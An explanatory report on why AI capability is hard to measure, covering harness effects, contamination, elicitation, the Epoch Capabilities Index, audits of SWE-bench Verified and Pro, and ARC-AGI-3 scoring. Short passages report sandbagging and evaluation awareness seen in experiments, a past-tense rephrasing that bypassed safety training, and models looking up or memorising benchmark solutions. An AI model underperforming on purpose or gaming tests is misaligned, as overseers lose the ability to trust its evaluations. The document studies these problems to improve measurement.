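# Why It Is Hard to Know How Capable Advanced AI Is

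## What it means to know how capable an AI system is

General-purpose AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude write software, answer questions in science and law, and carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers call the most capable models at any given time frontier models, whether or not they have been released. Even people who follow frontier models closely disagree about what these models can do, because every estimate relies on tests, reports and impressions that can be inaccurate.

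Governments need to know how capable AI is because they have to decide on rules before the evidence is complete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", since a government that acts early may lock in a useless rule, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety policies that make a model's safeguards and release depend on the capabilities found in evaluations ("evals"), as Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) points out. Employers choose between models partly by their scores, although the top models on coding leaderboards are often only a few percentage points apart, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Researchers want to know what drives progress and how it will affect the economy,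 two of the themes in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

When people say that an AI system is good at something, they may mean any of five things. One is its capability, which is what it can do under the best set-up and effort available. For Ana, a learner driver who hopes to work for a delivery firm, capability is the best driving she can do when she is rested, in a car she knows, and with a good map. Another is performance in one test. Ana's driving test is a single drive on a single morning, and she may fail because the clutch sticks or pass because she practised on the same streets.

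Reliability is the share of ordinary journeys that she completes without a mistake. If she parks well at every second attempt, she has the capability to park, and no firm will give her a van. For AI the difference is large. The best systems of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person just over two hours. For success four times out of five, the tasks had to shrink to about 25 minutes. (Such a length, at a stated success rate, is a model's time horizon.)

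Usefulness at work is whether the firm's parcels arrive sooner once Ana has the van, which also depends on the warehouse, the traffic and the colleague who checks her route. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of an AI agent, a system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision. The agent wrote working code, but people still had to fix the code's documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The rate of progress, the last of the five, is how fast Ana improves. Measuring it takes at least two tests whose marks mean the same thing. A critic who points to a botched spreadsheet and a developer who points to a medal in mathematics may both be right, because the critic is talking about reliability and the developer about capability.

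### From a trained model to a public belief

People have to infer an AI system's capability because they can't observe it directly. What the public believes about a trained model depends on how it was set up, tested and scored, and on what was published. An error at any of these steps can make the estimate too low or too high.

Tests of publicly available models can understate how capable the most advanced AI is. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have more capable unreleased models, which they have trained and may use internally but have not made available to the public. Tests can also overstate a model's capability if its training data contains the test's tasks or answers, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it appears to work out, and most developers neither track nor disclose contamination.

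Test results also depend on the set-up. A language model by itself only produces text. To have it repair a program, testers wrap it in a harness, or scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and passes on its actions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, by up to 11%, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The interface through which testers reach the model also affects results. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one test between its own interface and the standard one. A poor set-up therefore makes a model look weaker than it is, while a harness tuned to one model and one test makes the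 model look stronger than it will be elsewhere.

The computing resources available to a model also affect its score. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, with the same harness, on the same set of command-line tasks under six different resource limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher under the most generous limit than under the strictest. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the model could install large software packages and run heavy test programs, which let it solve tasks it had failed before. Anthropic advises distrusting any lead of less than 3 points on such tests unless the configurations match.

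The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Some benchmarks understate ability because they contain tasks that no one could solve. Apollo Research notes that many of the 2,294 programming problems in the original SWE-bench lacked necessary information, so models failed them regardless of ability. Multiple-choice questions can overstate ability, because a model can often reach the right option by a shortcut.

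Errors also occur when testers turn answers into a score. Many testers reach a model through an outside company's servers, and Epoch AI found that some servers cut answers short or returned error messages. In its experiment, an error that persisted through the retries counted as a wrong answer, which substantially lowered some models' scores. A score can also be too high if an agent with web access finds a page that reproduces part of the problem and gets credit for work it didn't do.

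Developers may publish only their most flattering results, a risk that Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges for any collection that relies on developers' results. Independent reviews avoid that bias but lag behind the field. Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026 on evidence from before December 2025, and they describe their work as a static snapshot of a moving field. Readers can also misinterpret the results. Someone who sees a model miscount the objects in a photograph may conclude that it cannot do hard mathematics, while a reader told that a model scores over 80% on graduate-level science questions may conclude that it could do most of a scientist's job. Neither inference holds, because current systems do well at some very hard tasks and badly at some easy ones.

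### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

A driver who parks cleanly once has shown that she can park, but if she fails once, the cause may be her skill, the car or the instructions. The same is true of an AI model, provided that it did not succeed by cheating or recalling the answer. This is why evaluators use elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

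METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for autonomous abilities, measured this early. In a report on how much safety margin testers should add to their results, METR (2024) gave 195 tasks to different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The raw model, which had only had its initial training on text, succeeded on 5%. The version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions reached 30% in the same simple harness. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the most promising of eight possible actions at every step, which raised the result to 38%. The report called gains of this kind an "elicitation gap". OpenAI's further training alone improved results about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

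However, METR had spent only a day or two trying to get better performance from the raw model, and the rise from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant. METR tentatively took the second result as a sign that large gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model competently for such work, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Performance was easy to lower, since two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

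A tester who finds no sign of a capability has to decide how hard to keep looking. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models for safety, wrote that the field had no principled way to quantify that effort and no way to derive an upper limit on a model's capability from tests. It compared the problem to finding jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model answer harmful requests. Developers search for jailbreaks before release, and users then find new ones within hours or days. Apollo grants that a failed search is some evidence that the model lacks the capability, but says it is strong evidence only if the search was exhaustive.

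Models can add to the difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become more common. They also report that researchers have observed sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, in experiments.

Apollo's larger complaint was that too few adequate evaluations exist. In November 2024 it coined the term "evals gap" for the difference between the evaluations needed to make rigorous claims about safety and those available. A good suite of tests can take a small research team months to build, and most existing suites check only a sample of the behavior they are meant to measure. Apollo thought that money, people and time could close the gap. *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, a reader's reply on the forum LessWrong, asked why anyone should believe that effective evaluations are possible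 even in principle. Apollo seems to have the better case on coverage, since more tests do cover more situations, but the doubt remains about elicitation, because no number of additional tests can establish an upper limit on what a system can do.

### How an index combines many benchmarks

A single benchmark also stops distinguishing the best models once they all score very high, which is called saturation. *Interpreting ECI*, by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. A model that scores 99% may be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. To compare models across longer periods, Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks to compute a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*.

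The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Suppose that model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. Test 2 links them. With enough such links a statistical procedure can estimate how hard every test is and how capable every model is, all at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

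Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

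| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes an increase of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply within a narrow range of capability and hardly at all outside it.

Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and its points are not percentages. GPT-5 is therefore not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a chess player rated 2,300 is not 15% better than one rated 2,000. A model with a single ECI score can also get very different marks on different tests. GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 141.96, scored 78% on mock papers for an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath,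 a much harder set of problems.

Sources disagree about whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress. Epoch AI says that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise at the same rate. *General capability*, an essay on the units of AI progress, compares the index with IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. This matters little for ranking models but more for claims that progress has sped up, which depend on the intervals. Flaws in the benchmark scores also affect the index. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that different models were generally run in different harnesses to produce the scores Epoch AI collects from outside. Epoch AI's own test runs reduce the harness problem but don't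 remove it.

### How far tests predict behaviour in use

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap", a term almost identical to Apollo's, for a different problem, the difference between a system's results in tests before release and its usefulness or risk in the world afterwards. The gap arises partly because some benchmarks don't measure the skill they are named after, and partly because behaviour can change while scores stay the same. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every use. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has bypassed some models' safety training.

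Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests often overstate how useful AI systems are in practice, because real work is messier than a controlled task. They also warn that testers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. Both can be true, because a system can do well on a tidy test but struggle in an office, and evaluators have less time to find a hidden ability than millions of users will. The systems behind this evidence are no longer the newest, but more capable models can have both problems too.

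### The nine cases

Nine cases from 2025 and 2026 show these errors in practice. In each, the measured, reported or believed capability of AI systems differed from their actual capability, and the public record is good enough to trace the cause. The cases include both overestimates and underestimates. They can't be used to work out how often estimates are wrong, because the selection leaves out accurate ones.

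Four of the cases concern tests: the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the two scores that one model received on ARC-AGI-3 on a single day, METR's attempt to measure time horizons near the limit of its tasks, and the ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 to recognise an evaluation. A fifth, METR's trial with software developers, compares people's sense of their own speed with measured times. Two cases concern restricted access, one about Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased mathematics model, the other about METR's work inside Anthropic. The last two concern how evidence reaches its readers, one about research papers that test old models, the other about the public reaction to the launch of GPT-5.

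## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test that stopped measuring coding

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that was the standard way to compare AI models' programming ability for about eighteen months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the tests reject correct solutions, and models had been trained on some of the answers.

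Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and copy. Someone reported a bug or asked for a feature, and the project's maintainers accepted a code change that dealt with it. The model gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before that change, and writes its own fix. A program then runs two groups of tests, which the model never sees. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the report is dealt with, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model has to pass all the tests to get credit for the task.

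The tests replace a human reviewer, which makes grading cheap and identical for every model. However, the projects' developers wrote most of them to check one particular change, so they can reject a different change that also solves the problem. This was one reason many tasks in the original SWE-bench of 2023 were unsolvable. To make the Verified version, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

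### How the scores rose

In October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench. In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified version. Part of that jump may come from the removal of unsolvable tasks in the Verified version. By early 2025 the best models solved between 40% and 52% of the Verified tasks, and over the six months before February 2026 the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%.

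These numbers don't always refer to the same 500 tasks. OpenAI could run only 477 of them when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, according to work by Epoch AI cited in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The choice of harness also changes the result. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 describes performance on the test as "nearly 100%". This must refer to later models or to some other scale, because models weren't solving that share of the tasks in February.

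### The audit of 138 problems

When progress slowed near 80%, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It ran o3 64 times on every problem and selected the 138 (27.6% of the set) that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these problems, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

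The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to make diagrams show the types that a programmer has declared. The hidden tests load a function by the name the original developer gave it, `get_annotation`, but the report given to the model doesn't include that name. A model that solves the problem with a function called anything else fails before the tests can check whether its code works.

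In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy is based on a change that fixed three separate bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, which is where one would expect to find faulty tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the audit's 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. That would make 297 of the 500 tasks faulty, far more than the audit supports.

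### The highest score that honest work could reach

The 59.4% of 138 problems amounts to about 82, or 16.4% of the 500. If no honest fix could pass any of those 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result of February 2026, and the models would seem to have nearly finished the test.

But a faulty test may still accept some correct fixes. A model that happens to call its function `get_annotation` passes. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of such hidden requirements on a different coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Of its 98 graded stages of work, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file location that the description did not state and a reader could not infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Roughly one run in five still passed,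 whether by a lucky guess or because the model remembered the name. This would put the highest score a model could honestly reach on SWE-bench Verified somewhat above 83.6%.

The limit could also be lower than 83.6%, because OpenAI calls its 59.4% a minimum and its engineers did not review the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Some of those may have faulty tests too, which o3 passed because it had seen the answers. Nobody has established the actual limit, so 83.6% is only a rough guide to where the scores stop meaning much.

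### Memorised solutions

Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better. SWE-bench Verified was badly exposed to contamination because the projects, their release notes and the accepted fixes are on the public internet, where AI developers gather training data.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a new setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, and added it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the top score had risen over the preceding six months. But the model may not have memorised all the answers. It could have guessed some of them, and a human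 developer who knew Django's history might have added the same setting.

OpenAI then searched for contamination more systematically. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the accepted fix and the tests, and had it prompt three other models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. These were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A further model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given away the solution. All three tested models reproduced details of certain tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced the text of the problem and the exact fix.

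This is good evidence that every model OpenAI tested had been trained on some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how much of each model's score came from memorization. The Decoder also pointed out that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for criticizing the benchmark, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores. However, OpenAI reported contamination in its own model too, and anyone can compare the published answers with the original fixes.

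The two errors don't simply cancel out. OpenAI found that a model which has seen a problem in training is more likely to pass an underspecified test than one working only from the description, because the first model knows the detail that the description omits. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the answers rather than better programming.

### SWE-bench Pro and the same faults again

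OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Models questioned in the same way had shown fewer signs of memorisation there, and none had produced a complete accepted fix from memory. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then reviewed. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Many of the faults were of kinds already known from SWE-bench Verified. In one task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one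 space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

The audit also found lenient tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which raises scores even when a model has memorised nothing. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The top score of 80.3% is hard to explain if broken tasks are mostly impossible. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound and another 9.4% had lenient tests. Together these make up 75.3%, five points below the top score. By the agents' count, the gap is almost four points. The best model must therefore have passed a fair number of tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were misleading. It may have guessed some solutions or copied them. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro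 from its coding index in mid-June because some models had looked up the correct solution in the project's stored history of changes.

Mathematics benchmarks can have similar faults. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it corrected errors in 42% of the problems. If an error is in the answer key, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, just as it is when a coding test is too strict.

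### Fixes that pass and fixes that maintainers accept

Even a perfect set of tests would only show whether a fix works, not whether a project would want it. METR (2026) put that second question to maintainers, who decide which fixes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each fix.

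When the maintainers reviewed the human fixes a second time, they accepted only 68% of them. METR attributed the shortfall to noise in human judgement and divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, the share of fixes that maintainers would accept was still about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, compared with about 35 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

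Many of the rejected fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the code or failed to solve the reported problem, even though they had passed every test. METR also found what it considers weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than the test scores. The difference was no longer significant when METR kept only the models that had led the field at release.

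METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR also expects that better prompting would solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The study does show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified never meant that a model could take over 60% of a project's repairs. METR adds that this makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025, as it found in another study.

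METR's study found fewer valid fixes rejected by the tests than OpenAI's audit would suggest. METR assumed that a fix that fails the tests is a bad fix. To check this, its maintainers reviewed 31 failed fixes for 27 reported problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. If faulty tests were the usual reason for failure, the maintainers should have found several more. The sample is small, OpenAI's published examples come from projects other than METR's three, and maintainers also reject working code for its style. Still, the result suggests that many of the fixes that failed a faulty test were wrong anyway, and that repairing the tests would have raised the scores by less than 16 points.

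### Whether secret questions help

The obvious remedy for memorisation is to keep the questions secret. Some evidence that this helps comes from open models, which anyone can download and run. One analysis found that they trailed the best closed models by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but by only 4 to 6 months on public ones. The natural explanation is that the developers of open models trained more heavily on public tests, or on material resembling them, but there are others. Developers can tune their own set-up for a public benchmark and report the best result, while the owner of a private one usually runs every model the same way. Private tests may also happen to cover skills in which open models are weaker.

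A broader study seems to point the other way. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation. They measure saturation with an index:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the uncertainty in the difference between those scores. SE shrinks as the number of questions grows. If the top five scores differ by less than SE, R is small and the index approaches 1. On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

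That count depends on how the formula handles the number of questions in a test. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 80% and the fifth 76% on 500 questions. Treating the test as having about 22 questions gives an uncertainty of 12 points and an index of 0.90, or "very high" saturation. Using all 500 gives an uncertainty of 2.6 points and an index of 0.10, which is "low". When the researchers used the full number of questions across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% remained in the same category. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less certain than the comparisons between groups of benchmarks.

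The comparison between public and private benchmarks is weak because only 4 of the 60 were private, far too few to rule out a real benefit from secrecy. More importantly, saturation and contamination are different problems. A secret test can keep memorised answers out of the scores and still saturate because the models have learned to do the tasks. Secrecy protects the meaning of a score while it lasts, but there is no reason to expect it to keep a test difficult. Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Benchmarks assembled by experts also seemed to saturate more slowly than others of a similar age.

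The newest coding tests keep tasks hidden and are better constructed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) has 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for it, 76 of which are hidden. A task is included only if the reference solution gets full marks and the untouched code gets none. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also accept other correct solutions and reject lazy or deliberately deceptive ones, which guards against tests that are too strict or too lenient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and three other models scored between 32% and 34%. Pigott chose tasks that were hard for current models, so the fact that these scores are lower than the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is not evidence of a decline.

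Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) argues that the usual design for reasoning benchmarks is obsolete. These benchmarks use plain-text tasks that are easy to grade and take a human expert a few hours at most, and leading models now do too well on them. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one of these features, or the requirement that human experts outperform the models. Tasks that take longer or are harder to grade will cost more to build, and graders will have more room to disagree.

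### What benchmarks can still do

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The summary of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), includes the usual complaints that researchers chase narrow goals and learn to game the test, and that good scores often fail to carry over to the real world. In a text published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he adds that statisticians advised locking test data in a vault, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet. The field advanced even though this approach should have failed.

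Hardt's explanation is that models lose accuracy when researchers test them on new data, but the model that did better on the old data usually still does better. His evidence comes largely from image recognition in the 2010s, before developers trained models on much of the public internet, so the pattern may not hold for today's language models.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether fixing a faulty benchmark changes how models rank. When Ding removed the tests with hidden requirements from SWE-Milestone, scores shifted within projects but the overall ranking held. Researchers at Stanford found that one benchmark accepted "$5" as an answer but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong, which lowers some models' scores more than others because models write answers differently. After the researchers revised one set of faulty benchmarks, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second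 place (Stanford University, 2025). When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8. Rankings seem to hold when a fault affects all models about equally, but it takes an audit to find out whether it does.

Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, thinks that critics and defenders of benchmarks often talk past each other. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes between using a score to guide research and using it to certify that a system is ready for a job. SWE-bench Verified guided research well while models were improving from solving a third of its tasks to solving about three quarters. It was never suited to certifying systems, as METR's maintainers showed, and by the time models reached 80% it had become a poor guide to research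 as well.

For buyers and regulators, who mostly want the certificate, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that no one should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail. Leaderboard operators would publish the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, list the hidden requirements in the tests, and report a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score could cover the 418 tasks in which OpenAI's engineers have not confirmed a fault.

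## ARC-AGI-3: two scores for one model on one day

A test with sound tasks can still give one model two very different scores, because the harness around the model affects the result. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI cites the higher score and considers the benchmark saturated, while ARC Prize uses the lower one to compare Astra with other models.

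### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by moving around and watching what happens. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55 "semi-private" games to produce the headline scores, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition.

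The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives this formula for a level:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%, and one that needs twice the baseline gets 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer does not lower a model's score. An AI that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level according to the paper's text, but up to 132% under the printed formula.

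Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, totaling 15. An AI that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. It would score about the same if it completed all five levels with nearly 60% more actions than the baseline. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of games that a model can solve.

The foundation set the baseline by paying members of the public in San Francisco to play the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. That is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored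 48% on the public games.

### The scores from March to September

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among the ten players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could distort this baseline, so the foundation switched to the median. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates both changes to 14 April.

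The launch scores changed as a result. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the lead with 0.37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. After the rescoring, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. A more lenient baseline can't explain why GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else probably changed too. The order meant little, because a score of 0.50% over 55 games is worth about a quarter of one game.

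Scores hardly moved for some time. GPT-5.5 reached 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was only time to test the model at "high" reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Its best score might have been higher. All of these results come from the harness that ARC Prize now calls Standard. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness in September.

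### What the two harnesses do differently

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so before every move the harness has to send it a text about the game so far. The model can use only what is in this text, called its context, which has a maximum length. Current models also write private reasoning before they answer, where they form and test ideas about the rules.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. It sends the model the current grid, its earlier moves and its visible replies, but discards its private reasoning after each move. If a model works out over several pages of reasoning that a red cell opens a door, but replies only with its next move, it will have to work out what the cell does again on the next turn.

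OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also describes how the harness cut off the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so a little over 40 grids reach that limit, and some games run to hundreds of moves. A model can preserve earlier information by writing good notes in its visible replies and copying them forward. Astra was unusually good at this and invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction.

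The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. The model's private reasoning stays available from one move to the next, although ARC Prize can't read it. When the conversation gets too long, a step called compaction replaces older material with a summary. The model loses some detail but can keep what it has learned about the rules. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

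Better memory raises the score because a model that still knows the rules doesn't waste moves on rediscovering them, and the formula squares the penalty for every wasted move. It also has a better chance of completing the later levels, which build on earlier rules and carry the most weight. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score at each level of reasoning effort and the cost of the run, which is about:

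| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

How much Astra reasoned greatly affected its score with the Standard harness but hardly affected it with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter also roughly halved the amount of text Astra processed and cut the time by almost three quarters.

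The bottom row suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little to retain, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction, or some other difference in how the harness handles the history, must account for much of that gain.

Oddly, Astra also did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. Or a model without private reasoning may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

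OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, retained reasoning and compaction raised that model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

### The dispute over the two scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the 99.9% score saturates the benchmark, and quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, who describes the result as effectively human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize doesn't dispute the score. It found that Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

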